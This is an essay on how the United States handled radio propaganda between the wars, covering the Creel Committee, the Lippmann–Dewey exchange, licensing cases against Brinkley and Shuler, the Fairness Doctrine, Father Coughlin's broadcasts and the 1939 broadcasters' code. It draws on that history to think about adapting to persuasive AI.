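# What the interwar response to radio propaganda suggests about adapting to persuasive AI

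## Radio and the fear of propaganda after the First World War

Propaganda is organised communication meant to move opinion or action toward an end the sender chose beforehand. Governments used it on an enormous scale in the First World War. For the next twenty years, people in the democracies argued about how it had affected them and what radio, a new medium, might let the next propagandist do. Teachers tried to show citizens how to spot the techniques, legislators and regulators wrote rules for broadcasters, and psychologists began to measure persuasion. Much of this happened in the United States, but Germany, Britain and the League of Nations also matter to this history.

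Persuasive AI now raises a similar problem. The term covers AI systems that change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through the text, speech or images they produce, above all in conversation. Radio and AI both entered ordinary homes quickly and alarmed people before anyone had good measurements of their effects, and the proposed remedies (rules, lessons and research) are much the same. Societal adaptation means the changes in law, institutions, education and habits that reduce the harm a technology does once it is in use. Because the radio case is over, historians can see what this adaptation involved, how long it took and which parts lasted. Early choices can last a long time. Schulman (2023), in *Today's Media Landscape Took Root a Century Ago*, traces today's commercial, advertising-funded media to decisions Americans made in the 1920s. The comparison is loose, though. A broadcaster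 said the same thing to everybody and could not hear the reply, whereas a chatbot answers one person at a time, and experimenters have only recently begun to measure the effect of this. A single episode, mostly in one country, can also support only modest conclusions.

### The Committee on Public Information

President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information in April 1917, a week after the United States entered the war, and put the journalist George Creel in charge. Until 1919, the Committee worked to win support for the war at home and for the American cause abroad. In *How We Advertised America*, Creel (1920) called it "a vast enterprise in salesmanship". By his count, more than 150,000 people worked for the Committee. They sent 75 million copies of some thirty booklets to American readers, supplied articles to the foreign-language press, and produced posters and feature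 films. In Chicago alone, two million people visited a war exposition in two weeks.

The nearest thing to broadcasting was the Four Minute Men, a corps of volunteers who gave short patriotic talks in cinemas, churches and union halls. Creel counted 75,000 speakers in 5,200 communities, and 755,190 speeches. (History Matters, a teaching website on American history, gives Creel's figure as over 7.5 million speeches, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) The Committee's bulletins advised the volunteers to spend perhaps 15 seconds on the opening, 45 on describing the war bond on sale and 15 on the final appeal, and to avoid stale slogans such as "Doing your bit".

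One bulletin from October 1917 printed a model speech in which the speaker begins by telling the audience he has just received word that a German spy among them is reporting to Berlin on how well the bonds are selling. The speech was printed in Washington for use across the country, so the speakers could not all have just received this news. Creel nevertheless maintained that the Committee had needed only the "straightforward presentation of facts". Its work abroad also contradicted that claim. According to JSTOR Daily's *The US Propaganda Machine of World War I*, the Committee's Moscow office spread false evidence that the Bolshevik revolutionaries were agents of the Kaiser.

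Disclosures about the other belligerents made matters worse. Americans had known about some of the German effort since 1915, when the *New York World* printed papers from the briefcase of a German official, Heinrich Albert, that showed secret spending to influence the American press. Allied propaganda came to light more slowly. In 1917 British newspapers had reported that the Germans were boiling down their own dead soldiers for fat; in December 1925 the British foreign secretary told Parliament that he accepted the German government's denial. Three years later the British politician Arthur Ponsonby published *Falsehood in War-Time*, a book of such stories. Americans who read the papers could reasonably conclude that both sides, and their own government, had aimed propaganda at them.

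Clyde Miller came to that conclusion early. In June 1918, as a reporter in Cleveland, he covered an antiwar speech by Eugene Debs, the socialist leader and presidential candidate. According to *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s* (Schiffrin, 2022), Miller called the federal prosecutor to say that Debs had broken the Espionage Act, kept up the pressure when Washington showed no interest in bringing a case, and then testified as a lead witness. Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison. Miller spent six months in France and came home believing that propaganda had tricked him. "I decided Debs was right and I was wrong," he wrote in 1963, though the conversion may have grown neater in his memory by then. It is hard to say how many Americans felt the same in the 1920s, because regular national opinion polls began only in the mid-1930s. The evidence is mostly books, articles and recollections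 like Miller's.

The war had also damaged the reputation of the word "propaganda". Creel's staff avoided it because the word, "in German hands, had come to be associated with deceit and corruption". Others wanted to use it as a neutral term. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How to Recognize Propaganda* (1927) treated propaganda as something every large group must use, and advised readers to trace it to its source before weighing whether it was true. Miller had founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis to teach the public how propaganda works. The Institute (1938) also defined propaganda without mentioning lies, as opinion or action designed to influence others "with reference to predetermined ends", and said it could be good or bad. Yet in the preface to the same volume, the Institute complained of a world in the grip of propaganda that was "suppressing, exaggerating, distorting". Critics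 objected, as Schiffrin notes, that the definition was so wide that it covered all persuasion. They had a point, since it would include a vaccination drive. The wide definition is still useful in practice because people can examine a technique without first having to prove that someone lied.

### Lippmann and Dewey

The journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey gave the two best-known answers to the question of how far citizens could be said to govern themselves if a government could manufacture enthusiasm for a war. The two never held a formal debate, though later writers often describe one.

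Lippmann had written propaganda leaflets for the American army in France, and drew on the experience in *Public Opinion* (1922). The book argues that people must form views about wars, strikes and tariffs they will never see, so they act on what Lippmann called the pictures in their heads. They assemble those pictures from scraps of news, in a few spare minutes a day, and fill the gaps with stereotypes they already hold. Whoever controls the news can therefore shape the pictures, and Lippmann coined the phrase "manufacture of consent" for this process. He thought more newspapers or better civics lessons would not solve the problem, because no one has the time or the access to be well informed about everything. He wanted bodies of independent experts to establish the facts and present them to the officials who make decisions. In a 1925 sequel, he compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator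 in the back row of a theatre.

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey accepted most of Lippmann's diagnosis. He agreed that modern industry affected people in ways they could neither see nor trace, and that the public could no longer recognise itself as a result. But he thought Lippmann had mistaken bad conditions for a fixed limit on human ability. In his view, people judge poorly when schools teach them to recite, when research findings never reach them, and when they seldom discuss shared problems with their neighbours, and he wanted to change those conditions. He also distrusted experts. He thought a class of specialists cut off from everyone else would come to serve its own interests and would lack knowledge that only the rest of the population had. He gave the example of a pinching shoe, which the wearer can feel even though a shoemaker may know best how to mend it.

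Lippmann and Dewey differed less over whether propaganda had fooled people than over whether practice could make them harder to fool. For Dewey, that meant practice in suspending judgment, which *The Construction of ‘Critical Thinking’* (Lamont, 2020) identifies as the core of what he meant by critical thinking. A person should find the assumptions and consider the alternatives before reaching a conclusion. Whether schools can teach this well enough to matter against a skilled propagandist is at least partly an empirical question, and neither man had data on it. The educators of the 1930s mostly sided with Dewey, though with some unease. In its preface, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis quoted Lippmann's deaf spectator and conceded that people in the modern world know only "a few things from experience", but it still prescribed education.

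### A voice in the home

Lippmann was writing about newspapers. When he published *Public Opinion* in 1922, about 60,000 American homes had a radio, according to Caldwell's *Retail Radio Sales in the United States, 1922-1949* (1950). The first commercially licensed station, KDKA in Pittsburgh, had gone on the air in 1920 from the roof of a Westinghouse factory, broadcasting presidential election returns that a local newspaper phoned in, but almost nobody owned a set to hear them. Radio then spread very fast. American RadioWorks, a public-radio documentary unit, counts five licensed stations in 1921 and 500 by 1924, and Caldwell counts a million homes with radio in 1923 and five million in 1926.

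The Census Bureau asked about radio in 1930 and 1940. The 1930 figures below come from American RadioWorks, the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience*, and the trade magazine *Broadcasting*, which printed the official count in December 1931. The 1940 figures come from the Bureau's *Sixteenth Census of the United States 1940* (1943).

| Share of homes with a radio | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|
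| United States | just over 40% | 82.8% |
| Urban homes | about half | 91.9% |
| Farm homes | 21% | 60.2% |
| New Jersey | 63.3% | 95.5% |
| Mississippi | 5.4% | 39.9% |

The number of homes with a radio rose from 12 million to 28 million during the Great Depression, but ownership was uneven. According to the Census Bureau's counts for 1940, 87 per cent of white homes had a radio, compared with 43 per cent of nonwhite homes and fewer than 30 per cent of farm homes in Mississippi. When commentators of the early 1930s wrote about radio's hold on "the masses", the audience was still disproportionately urban and northern.

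People who owned radios used them heavily. The psychologist Daniel Starch surveyed listeners for NBC between 1928 and 1930 and found that 80 per cent tuned in every day, for about two and a half hours, mostly as a family in the evening. By the end of the 1930s, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, the average set was on for five hours a day.

Radio brought the warmth and urgency of a living voice into people's sitting rooms, where millions heard it at the same moment and had no way to answer it. Print had reached millions for decades, and orators had filled halls for much longer, but a newspaper reader could stop, reread a paragraph or compare a rival paper, and someone in a hall could heckle or watch the neighbours' faces. Listening to the radio required no literacy and, once the family had paid for the set, no money. Creel had needed 75,000 volunteers and many months to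 carry a message around the country, but by the 1930s one speaker on a national network could do it in an evening.

In 1924 the science journalist Waldemar Kaempffert, whom Schulman quotes, predicted that radio would make scattered people "think in unison" and turn the president from an abstraction into a "real personality". He was hopeful about this, and many others looked forward to a national town meeting on the air. Anne O'Hare McCormick of the *New York Times* was less sure, and wrote in 1932 that listening had a "dazing, almost anesthetic effect upon the mind". Neither writer had measured radio's effects. They were giving their impressions of a medium barely a decade old, and they already believed that posters and four-minute speeches had persuaded the country to go to war.

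### Four possible responses

In a lecture at Town Hall in New York on 20 February 1939, Miller said that one can suppress propaganda, answer it with counterpropaganda (persuasion for the other side), or analyse it. He had listed the same three choices when the Institute opened in October 1937. Time reported them then, adding that Miller was himself "one of the most skillful propagandists of his time".

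Miller dismissed suppression as undemocratic and contrary to the Constitution. That argument was nearly sufficient for the press but weaker for radio, because broadcasters legally needed a federal licence, which the government could decline to renew.

Miller thought counterpropaganda was legitimate, but he warned that it "often intensifies cleavages". The Committee on Public Information had practised it by answering German claims with American ones. The remaining option was analysis, which meant teaching people to ask who is trying to persuade them, by what means and for what purpose. Miller argued that analysis carried no risk, since examination could not hurt propaganda for a good cause. His argument assumes that people who learn to take messages apart will still believe the sound ones. Some contemporaries feared that they would grow cynical instead.

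Claims like these need evidence, and psychologists were already trying to collect it by studying persuasion scientifically, a fourth response that Miller left off his list. In 1925 Goodwin Watson, a psychologist at Columbia University, published a test of what he called fair-mindedness. It measured whether people's opinions were consistent rather than correct, for instance by checking whether someone who disapproved of faith healing among Catholics also disapproved of it among Protestant evangelicals. Other psychologists soon devised scales for all sorts of attitudes, and Lamont reports that they published hundreds of articles on the subject within a few years.

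Researchers can measure attitudes before and after a speech to test whether it persuaded people, and they can use the same scale to test whether a lesson in resisting speeches worked. Watson suggested using his test to gauge how well sermons, films, posters and advertisements influenced opinion, and he declined to say that fair-mindedness was better than prejudice. An advertiser could use such a test as easily as a teacher could. When the Institute for Propaganda Analysis opened, it made the related complaint that most books on propaganda served the propagandist rather than the public.

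## American radio licensing and the stations of Brinkley and Shuler

Congress took control of American radio in 1927 because stations were drowning one another out, a situation the Federal Judicial Center describes as "chaos on the airwaves". The Radio Act of 1912, drafted mainly for wireless telegraphy, let the Secretary of Commerce issue licences. Herbert Hoover, who held the post from 1921, tried to use those licences to give each broadcaster a wavelength, a power limit and set hours. But federal judges held in 1923 that he had to license every applicant who met the Act's terms, and in 1926 that he could not add conditions of his own. When Hoover asked the Justice Department what powers he had left, William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, replied in July 1926 that he had very few. With minor exceptions, a station could choose its own hours, power and wavelength, as long as it stayed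 out of a band reserved for the government.

Kahn (1984), in *Documents of American Broadcasting*, reprints Donovan's letter and many of the later rulings. According to Kahn, Hoover gave up and urged the industry to regulate itself, and broadcasters then switched frequencies, raised their power and put some 200 new stations on the air. In December President Calvin Coolidge asked Congress for a law. He complained of interference, overcrowded wavelengths and a service that had "drifted into such chaos" that it might lose its value, but he did not mention propaganda. The next day he signed a stopgap that limited broadcasting licences to ninety days, and he signed the full Act in February 1927, more than six years after KDKA's first broadcast.

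### What the Radio Act required

The *United States Radio Act of 1927* set up a Federal Radio Commission of five members, no more than three from one party, and gave it the powers Hoover had lacked. Nobody could own a frequency. Licences lasted at most three years, and the commissioners were to grant or renew one only if this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". This test, the public interest standard, came from public utility law, and Congress left it undefined. If the commissioners had doubts about an application, they had to hold a hearing, and an applicant who lost could appeal to the Court of Appeals in Washington.

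The justification for licensing was the scarcity of frequencies. Two stations within range of each other cannot use the same frequency at the same time, so there were fewer channels than people who wanted them. Officials had to choose who could broadcast, whereas they did not have to choose who could own a printing press.

A few clauses dealt with speech directly. A station that let one candidate for public office speak had to give the others the same opportunity and could not censor what they said. It was free, however, to refuse all of them. Stations had to announce who had paid for any sponsored material. Section 29 denied the commission "the power of censorship" and forbade any rule that would interfere with free speech by radio, although it also banned obscene, indecent or profane language.

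Section 29 was hard to reconcile with the public interest standard. Commissioners choosing between two applicants for one channel would sooner or later consider what each broadcast, and by 1929 the Federal Radio Commission was doing so. In its decision on the Great Lakes Broadcasting Company, which Kahn reprints, the commissioners argued that a station should serve its whole audience with a mixture of music, news, religion, education and discussion. They wanted "free and fair competition of opposing views" on public questions, but thought a station run to spread one group's doctrine could not provide that, since there was "not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought".

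The commissioners called such outlets "propaganda stations", but said they meant nothing derogatory by it. They objected to the stations' purpose, whether or not anyone on them had lied. Existing ones could generally stay on the air, but the commissioners would give the better channels and hours to general stations. Advertising also served private ends, but they made an exception for it because it paid for everything else. They wrote that listeners would know an advertisement for what it was, "whereas propaganda is difficult to recognize". Congress had passed the law to stop interference, but within two years the commissioners were using it to rank broadcasters by what they said and why.

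### Brinkley's prescriptions

John Brinkley had bought his medical degrees from diploma mills and made a fortune implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their virility. He also ran KFKB, a 5,000-watt station in Milford, Kansas. Three times a day, he spent half an hour on the "medical question box", answering letters from listeners he had never met. They described their symptoms and signed with code names. Brinkley named each illness on the air and recommended one or more of his own medicines, which the public knew only by number. Listeners bought the medicines from druggists in the Brinkley Pharmaceutical Association. For each sale, the druggist paid a fee that went to the station.

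In one example from the court record, Brinkley announced that a correspondent from Dresden, Kansas, "probably" had gall stones, then corrected himself to kidney stones and prescribed numbers 80, 50 and 64, with plenty of water. On 1 April 1930 he dealt with 44 patients and recommended his own prescriptions to 34 of them. From February to April that year the station took in $37,901, about nine-tenths of it from the druggists' association and Brinkley's hospital.

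When KFKB applied to renew its licence, the commissioners held three days of hearings in May 1930 and voted three to two against renewal. The majority said that prescribing for patients a doctor has never seen was "inimical to the public health and safety", and that Brinkley was running the station only for his own benefit. The Court of Appeals let him stay on the air while it considered *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission*, and ruled against him in February 1931. According to Kahn, this was the first time a court had confirmed that the commission could weigh a station's past programmes when deciding whether to renew its licence.

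Brinkley's side argued that the refusal was censorship, which Section 29 prohibited. The judges answered that censorship meant examining material before its release, and the commissioners had not asked to see any scripts. They had only considered the applicant's past conduct, which the court thought a sensible guide to his future conduct, citing Matthew's Gospel: "by their fruits ye shall know them". This answered only half the objection. As Kahn points out, Section 29 also barred any condition that interfered with free speech, and the judges did not discuss that part. The trade magazine Radio Doings read the ruling broadly, as a sign that the commission should step in whenever a station carried too much advertising or the wrong kind.

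Brinkley moved his broadcasts to a station in Mexico, just across the border from Texas, with a signal that carried far into the United States. The commission had no authority over a Mexican transmitter, so in the Communications Act of 1934 Congress made it illegal, without the commission's permission, to produce a programme in an American studio and send it to a foreign station for broadcast back into the country. Kahn reports that Brinkley still reached American listeners from Mexico for another decade after the 1931 ruling, although Kansas took away his medical licence. Losing KFKB, his Kansas station, made broadcasting somewhat less convenient for him, but nobody measured whether fewer people took his medicines as a result.

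### Shuler's sermons

Robert Shuler, the minister of Trinity Methodist Church, South, in Los Angeles, is the more troubling case because he used his station to spread opinions rather than sell medicine. His church held the licence of KGEF, which broadcast for about 23 hours a week, but the commissioners found that in practice he owned and dominated it. He attacked judges while they were hearing cases, and courts twice convicted him of trying to obstruct justice by radio. He accused the bar association of sinister motives in recommending judges, and called the city's labour temple a bootlegging and gambling joint. He spoke slightingly of Jews and bitterly of the Roman Catholic Church. He once announced that he had damaging information about an unnamed prominent man and would reveal it unless someone contributed a hundred dollars, and several people paid.

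KGEF applied to renew its licence in September 1930, and many citizens objected. The commission's examiner heard ninety witnesses the following January and recommended renewal, but the commissioners overruled him. Their reasons included Shuler's attacks on the Catholic Church, his two convictions, and their view that his broadcasts were "sensational rather than instructive". The last reason is troubling because many newspapers would have failed the same test.

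In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission*, decided in November 1932, the church relied on the Constitution as well as the Radio Act. Justice Groner, writing for the Court of Appeals, accepted that the First Amendment stops the government from restraining speech in advance, but he did not think it obliged the government to renew the licence of someone who had used it "to broadcast defamatory and untrue matter". Shuler could still criticise officials and religions, and even slander people if he was ready to answer for it in court, but he could not demand a radio channel to do so. Groner also rejected the claim that the commission had taken the church's property without compensation, because a licence was a temporary permission that the government could withdraw in the public interest.

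Groner treated radio differently from newspapers. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a decision he cited, the Supreme Court had ruled that a state could not shut down a newspaper for printing scandalous attacks on officials. A publisher could therefore keep his press after the kind of campaign that led to Shuler losing his station. Groner's reason was partly scarcity and partly radio's reach. He wrote that a broadcaster could offend thousands of people across the country and face a slander suit only if a victim chose to bring one. Without some control, he warned, radio would turn from a boon into "a scourge". Unlike Brinkley, Shuler could not keep his station on the air during the appeal, because the court refused to suspend the commission's order. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1933.

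### Abusers, outsiders and the networks

There is a decent case that licensing curbed real abuse. Brinkley was treating strangers by post, and Shuler had more or less solicited hush money on the air. Both got a hearing and an appeal, and the commissioners based their decisions on what the two men had actually broadcast. The decisions did not lead to widespread refusals. Kahn describes the Federal Communications Commission, which took over in 1934, as timid about refusing licences because of programmes. It preferred broad policy statements and what he calls "regulation by raised eyebrow", such as a critical speech by a commissioner. When it did refuse a renewal over programmes, it usually had other grounds too, particularly that the broadcaster had misled it.

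Decisions about who got a strong signal and good evening hours affected many more broadcasters than outright refusals did, and they were the main target of the broadcast reform movement of the early 1930s. According to McChesney's *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy*, the reformers argued that commercial broadcasting could not meet the communication needs of a democracy and that non-profit stations should therefore have the dominant role. The losing side included labour, education and religion, according to Campbell's *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*. Mazzocco, in *Radio's New Deal*, complains that most histories of the struggle tell it from the broadcasters' point of view, which may explain why the outcome later came to look inevitable.

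Evidence supported the reformers. In the mid-1920s, Schulman notes, universities, churches and civic groups ran about a third of American stations. The government then created forty "clear channels", each free of interference from other stations, and gave nearly all the licences to commercial broadcasters that belonged to NBC or CBS or soon would. Officials justified this on engineering grounds, because these companies had the best equipment. The equipment standard was neutral on its face, but college stations with small budgets were bound to do badly under it. The commission's remarks about propaganda stations also favoured commercial broadcasters, since they treated an advertiser's private purpose as acceptable and a union's or a church's as suspect.

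By the end of 1938, according to commission figures in Kahn, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to national networks, and NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85 per cent of night-time broadcasting power. It is hard to say how much the commission caused this. Networks could also spread the cost of an expensive programme over dozens of stations, which no college could do, and they might well have dominated under a different licensing policy.

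The case of WIBO and WPCC, two Chicago stations that shared a frequency, fits neither side's story very well. WIBO was a profitable outlet for NBC programmes. WPCC belonged to the North Shore Church and broadcast sermons, religious music and talks about the church's work. The commission took the frequency from both and gave it to WJKS in Gary, Indiana, a steel town where many residents were immigrants. WJKS broadcast for Hungarian, Polish, Mexican and Lithuanian listeners, among others, and gave safety talks for mill workers. Illinois had more than its share of stations under the quotas Congress had set in 1928, and Indiana had less. The commissioners also found that Chicago listeners could hear similar programmes elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1933. The reformers might have predicted that a church would lose its station, but a network affiliate lost its place too, and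 WJKS served people whom the networks mostly ignored.

The reformers' best chance came when Congress rewrote the law in 1934. Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit broadcasters, but the Senate voted the proposal down. The commission eventually acted against the networks in 1941, when it banned contracts that kept affiliates from carrying rival programmes. It had found that NBC and CBS used such contracts in 1939 to stop their affiliates from broadcasting the World Series. The ban gave commercial stations more freedom to choose their programmes, but did little for the colleges and churches that no longer had stations.

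### From a ban on editorials to the Fairness Doctrine

The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the Federal Radio Commission with the seven-member Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Museum of Broadcast Communications notes that the Act kept the public interest standard. The equal-opportunities rule for candidates and the ban on censorship also survived. The Act did not settle what station owners could say about politics on their own stations, and over the next fifteen years the commissioners gave two nearly opposite answers.

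The first came from Boston, where John Shepard's Yankee Network used its station WAAB from early 1937 to September 1938 to broadcast editorials that backed candidates and took sides in public controversies. When WAAB's licence came up for renewal, the Mayflower Broadcasting Corporation applied for the same frequency. One of Mayflower's owners was a former Yankee employee who had already complained to the FCC about the editorials. The commissioners rejected Mayflower, which had misrepresented facts in its application and lacked the money to run a station. They renewed WAAB's licence in January 1941, but only after Shepard had sworn that the editorials had stopped and would not return. They wrote that a licence holder had a duty to present all sides of important questions, and that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate".

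Broadcasters took the Mayflower decision as a complete ban on editorials. No court ever tested it, because WAAB had kept its licence and had nothing to appeal. Few owners seem to have minded much. The industry's 1939 code already discouraged editorials, and most stations were more interested in selling advertising than in airing controversial views. The decision suited the networks well enough and was hardest on owners who had gone into radio to express their opinions.

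After the war the commissioners reconsidered. They heard 49 witnesses in the spring of 1948, while journalists were accusing George Richards, who owned powerful stations in Los Angeles, Detroit and Cleveland, of slanting the news. In June 1949 they announced what became known as the Fairness Doctrine. The doctrine required stations to give reasonable time to controversial public issues and to make sure that listeners heard the opposing views. Owners could now editorialise if they met both duties. The commissioners reasoned that an owner with strong views would find ways to favour his side anyway, through his choice of speakers and commentators, and that the public had "less to fear from the open partisan than from the covert propagandist".

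Frieda Hennock, a commissioner who dissented, agreed with the aim but thought the FCC could not enforce it. The agency had no good way of detecting unfairness, and its only penalty was to take away the licence, perhaps years after the offence. She would have kept the ban on editorials until someone found a better method.

The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station carried a programme in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the author Fred Cook, then refused Cook time to reply. The justices ruled that the station had to give him the time. They reasoned that frequencies were still scarce and that the listeners' right to hear a range of views outweighed the broadcaster's right to choose what to air.

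The FCC itself then turned against the doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* sets out the argument the agency published in 1985. Complaints nearly always concerned stations that had covered an issue one-sidedly, and hardly ever those that had ignored it, so the safest course was to avoid controversy. One radio station in southern California, for example, said it had dropped a series on religious cults after weighing the cost of a possible complaint. Much of this evidence came from broadcasters who wanted the rule abolished, but the incentive they described was real and followed from how the doctrine worked. Cable and satellite had also weakened the argument from scarcity.

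In 1986 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never made the fairness doctrine a statutory duty, which left the FCC free to abandon it. Congress tried to write the doctrine into law the following year, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed the bill in June, as the Federalist Society notes. Later in 1987 the FCC declared the doctrine unconstitutional and refused to enforce it against a television station in Syracuse, New York. The equal-opportunities rule for candidates outlasted the doctrine because Congress had put the rule in the statute in 1927, and the FCC could not repeal it.

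## Father Coughlin and the broadcasters' code of 1939

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in suburban Detroit, became one of the best-known political speakers in the United States. He never held a broadcasting licence but bought time on other people's stations, so the federal commissioners who had acted against Brinkley and Shuler had no licence of his to refuse. The station owners, who earned money from his Sunday talks, had to decide whether to keep selling him time.

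### The radio priest

Coughlin began broadcasting religious talks from the Detroit station WJR in 1926. When the Depression came, he turned almost entirely to politics and economics, and blamed bankers and Marxists for the misery of ordinary people. CBS picked up the programme in 1930. The network dropped it a year later because Coughlin refused to tone it down, according to Tianyi Wang's *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (2020).

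This did him little harm. He bought time from individual stations instead, and by 1936 he had a network of 33, none of them in the South. Listeners sent him more than 10,000 letters a day, often with a small donation inside, and he hired over a hundred clerks to process them. His voice was a large part of his appeal. Interviewed for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang quoted the writer Wallace Stegner on its "confidential intimacy", which brought back people who had already turned the dial past him.

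Coughlin clearly had an enormous audience, but nobody counted it. Writers often credit him with 30 million weekly listeners. One basis for that figure is a Gallup poll from April 1938, in which 27.5 per cent of respondents said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election. They were recalling a habit from about seventeen months earlier, and each could decide what "regularly" meant. Applied to adults alone, the percentage gives a little over 20 million listeners. It reaches 30 million only if it is applied to most of the country's children as well.

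In 1933 Coughlin told these listeners that the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin". He soon grew impatient with the president, who ignored his ideas for ending the Depression, and in November 1934 he founded the National Union for Social Justice to promote them. These ideas included a living annual wage and public ownership of banking, power and oil. By 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a betrayer who served both communists and international bankers. Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in the surviving transcripts. In 1933 two-thirds were favourable and none hostile, while in 1936 almost 80 per cent were hostile and none favourable. That summer Coughlin helped found the Union Party. It ran William Lemke, a congressman from North Dakota, for president, but Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states.

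### Hills, signals and the 1936 vote

Roosevelt might have won by even more without Coughlin's broadcasts, so his landslide doesn't show that they were ineffective. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) estimates their effect by comparing counties with good and bad reception of Coughlin's signal. His stations were mostly in large northern cities, though, and people near them might have voted differently even without the broadcasts.

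Wang got round this by using hills. From the location, power and height of each transmitter, he calculated how strong the signal was in every county, and how strong it would have been if the ground were perfectly smooth. He then estimated an equation of this form:

*Roosevelt's vote share = β × actual signal + γ × smooth-ground signal + county characteristics + state effects + error*

The smooth-ground term accounts for the transmitters' distance and power, so β measures the effect of obstacles between the transmitters and the county, such as a ridge that weakens reception in one county but not in another at the same distance. The county characteristics include the county's own terrain, its population in the 1930 census and its past votes.

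In 1,978 counties outside the South, a signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical-sized difference between counties) cut Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points. The Republicans gained about two of those points. Roosevelt lost more, about 3.4 points, in the most Catholic quarter of counties. Even so, Wang calculates that with one standard deviation more exposure in every state, Roosevelt would have lost only one more state, New Hampshire.

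Several checks support the result. The 1936 signal did not predict how counties had voted between 1920 and 1932, and the signals of NBC and CBS stations that did not carry Coughlin had no comparable effect. Three-quarters of his 1936 stations had already carried him in 1933, when he was praising Roosevelt, so he is very unlikely to have chosen them to hurt the president. Comparisons between neighbouring counties gave estimates of about 1.0 to 2.1 points. However, when the South was included, the estimate fell to 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so it could not be statistically distinguished from zero.

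Wang also calculates a persuasion rate, which is the share of would-be Roosevelt voters in Coughlin's audience whom the broadcasts turned against Roosevelt. In the Gallup poll, a one-standard-deviation stronger signal was associated with a 12.1-point increase in regular listening. The model predicts that without the broadcasts Roosevelt would have won 70.7 per cent of the vote in these counties. Dividing the 2.4 points he lost for the same increase in signal by 12.1 per cent of 70.7 gives a persuasion rate of 28 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent in an earlier study of Fox News.

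That number has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points, so anything from about 11 to 46 per cent would fit the data, and the poll recorded only respondents' states. The predicted 70.7 per cent is hard to believe, because Roosevelt won 58.4 per cent in these counties and Coughlin would have had to lower his share by twelve points. If 30 per cent of people listened regularly, as in the poll outside the South, and he turned 28 per cent of the would-be Roosevelt voters among them, the loss would be only about six points. The evidence that the broadcasts hurt Roosevelt is a good deal stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

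Signal strength measures how easily people could hear Coughlin, so the estimate includes any effects of listeners later joining his National Union, subscribing to his newspaper, *Social Justice*, or arguing with their neighbours. The method also cannot separate the effect of his arguments from that of his voice or his standing as a priest. It assumes that hills between a county and a transmitter had no link to the 1936 vote except through radio reception, which the checks make plausible but cannot prove.

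### WMCA refuses a speech

In *Father Coughlin & the New Deal*, Tull (1965) describes Coughlin as becoming more extreme after the 1936 defeat and openly antisemitic in 1938. On 20 November that year, less than two weeks after the Kristallnacht attacks on Jews in Germany, he presented Nazism as a reaction to communism. Persecuting Jews was bad, he said, but the communists' persecution of Christians was worse. Time reported that he admitted using Nazi sources for his claim that Jews held 56 of the 59 seats on the Soviet party's Central Committee. He also accused Kuhn, Loeb and Co., a New York bank, of helping to pay for the Russian revolution, citing a British government paper. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Hayes, Noted Catholic Historian, Hits at Coughlin*, the bank denied the accusation and the British Library of Information showed that the paper did not exist.

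The New York station WMCA carried the speech, and its announcer then told listeners that Coughlin had "uttered certain mistakes of fact". For the following Sunday, WMCA and two stations in the Chicago area asked to see his script beforehand, and they refused to broadcast him when he did not send it. The judges in Brinkley's case had called this kind of advance inspection censorship, but a private company was free to demand it. WMCA's president, Donald Flamm, borrowed the language of the licensing law and said the broadcast would not be "in the public interest".

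Forty-eight other stations still carried Coughlin that Sunday and played a recording of the disputed speech, according to JTA's *YMCA Bars Coughlin Broadcasts, Condemns Inciting Speech* (the headline misprints WMCA as "YMCA"). About 300 of his supporters picketed WMCA's building every week over its decision, and JTA's *Coughlin Pickets, Anti-Nazis Stage Fist Fights on Broadway* reports that one protest ended in clashes with people handing out anti-Nazi pamphlets. In December the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, endorsed WMCA's refusal in principle. The chairman of the FCC declined to comment, according to the Heinl Radio Business Letter's *NAB Backs WMCA in Coughlin Case; FCC Silent* (1938).

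### How the code worked

The association's members adopted a new code at their convention in Atlantic City on 11 July 1939, by about six votes to one. It was a private rule, much like the usage policies that AI companies now write for themselves. Under the text that the National Association of Broadcasters (1939) published, stations had to provide time for controversial public questions and divide it fairly, but they could not sell it. The broadcasters gave three reasons:

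- Stations owed the public such discussion whether or not anyone would pay for it.
- A station that sold time to one side would have to sell it to everyone who asked, and would lose control of its schedule.
- If money decided who spoke, "a powerful public forum" would end up almost wholly in the hands of the rich. The broadcasters called this by far the most important reason.

The ban did not apply to election campaigns or ballot proposals, because the two sides would then want more time than stations could afford to give away. Sponsors could also pay for a regular forum programme if the station controlled its fairness. Another clause barred attacks on anyone's race or religion. According to Time's *Jewel Preserved*, every broadcaster knew that clause was aimed at Coughlin. The three big networks already refused to deal with him, so the clause was in effect a message to the independent stations.

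Under the code, Coughlin could still buy airtime for theology, or speak on free airtime if his opponents could answer him. Some of the drafters said openly that they expected to reduce his influence by cutting his hours and giving his critics free airtime, according to JTA's *Coughlin Programs Face First Test Under Radio Code on Controversial Issues*. In Clyde Miller's terms, the code combined suppression with counterpropaganda. Miller's Institute was trying the third option, analysis, and examined Coughlin's speeches in *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, published the same year.

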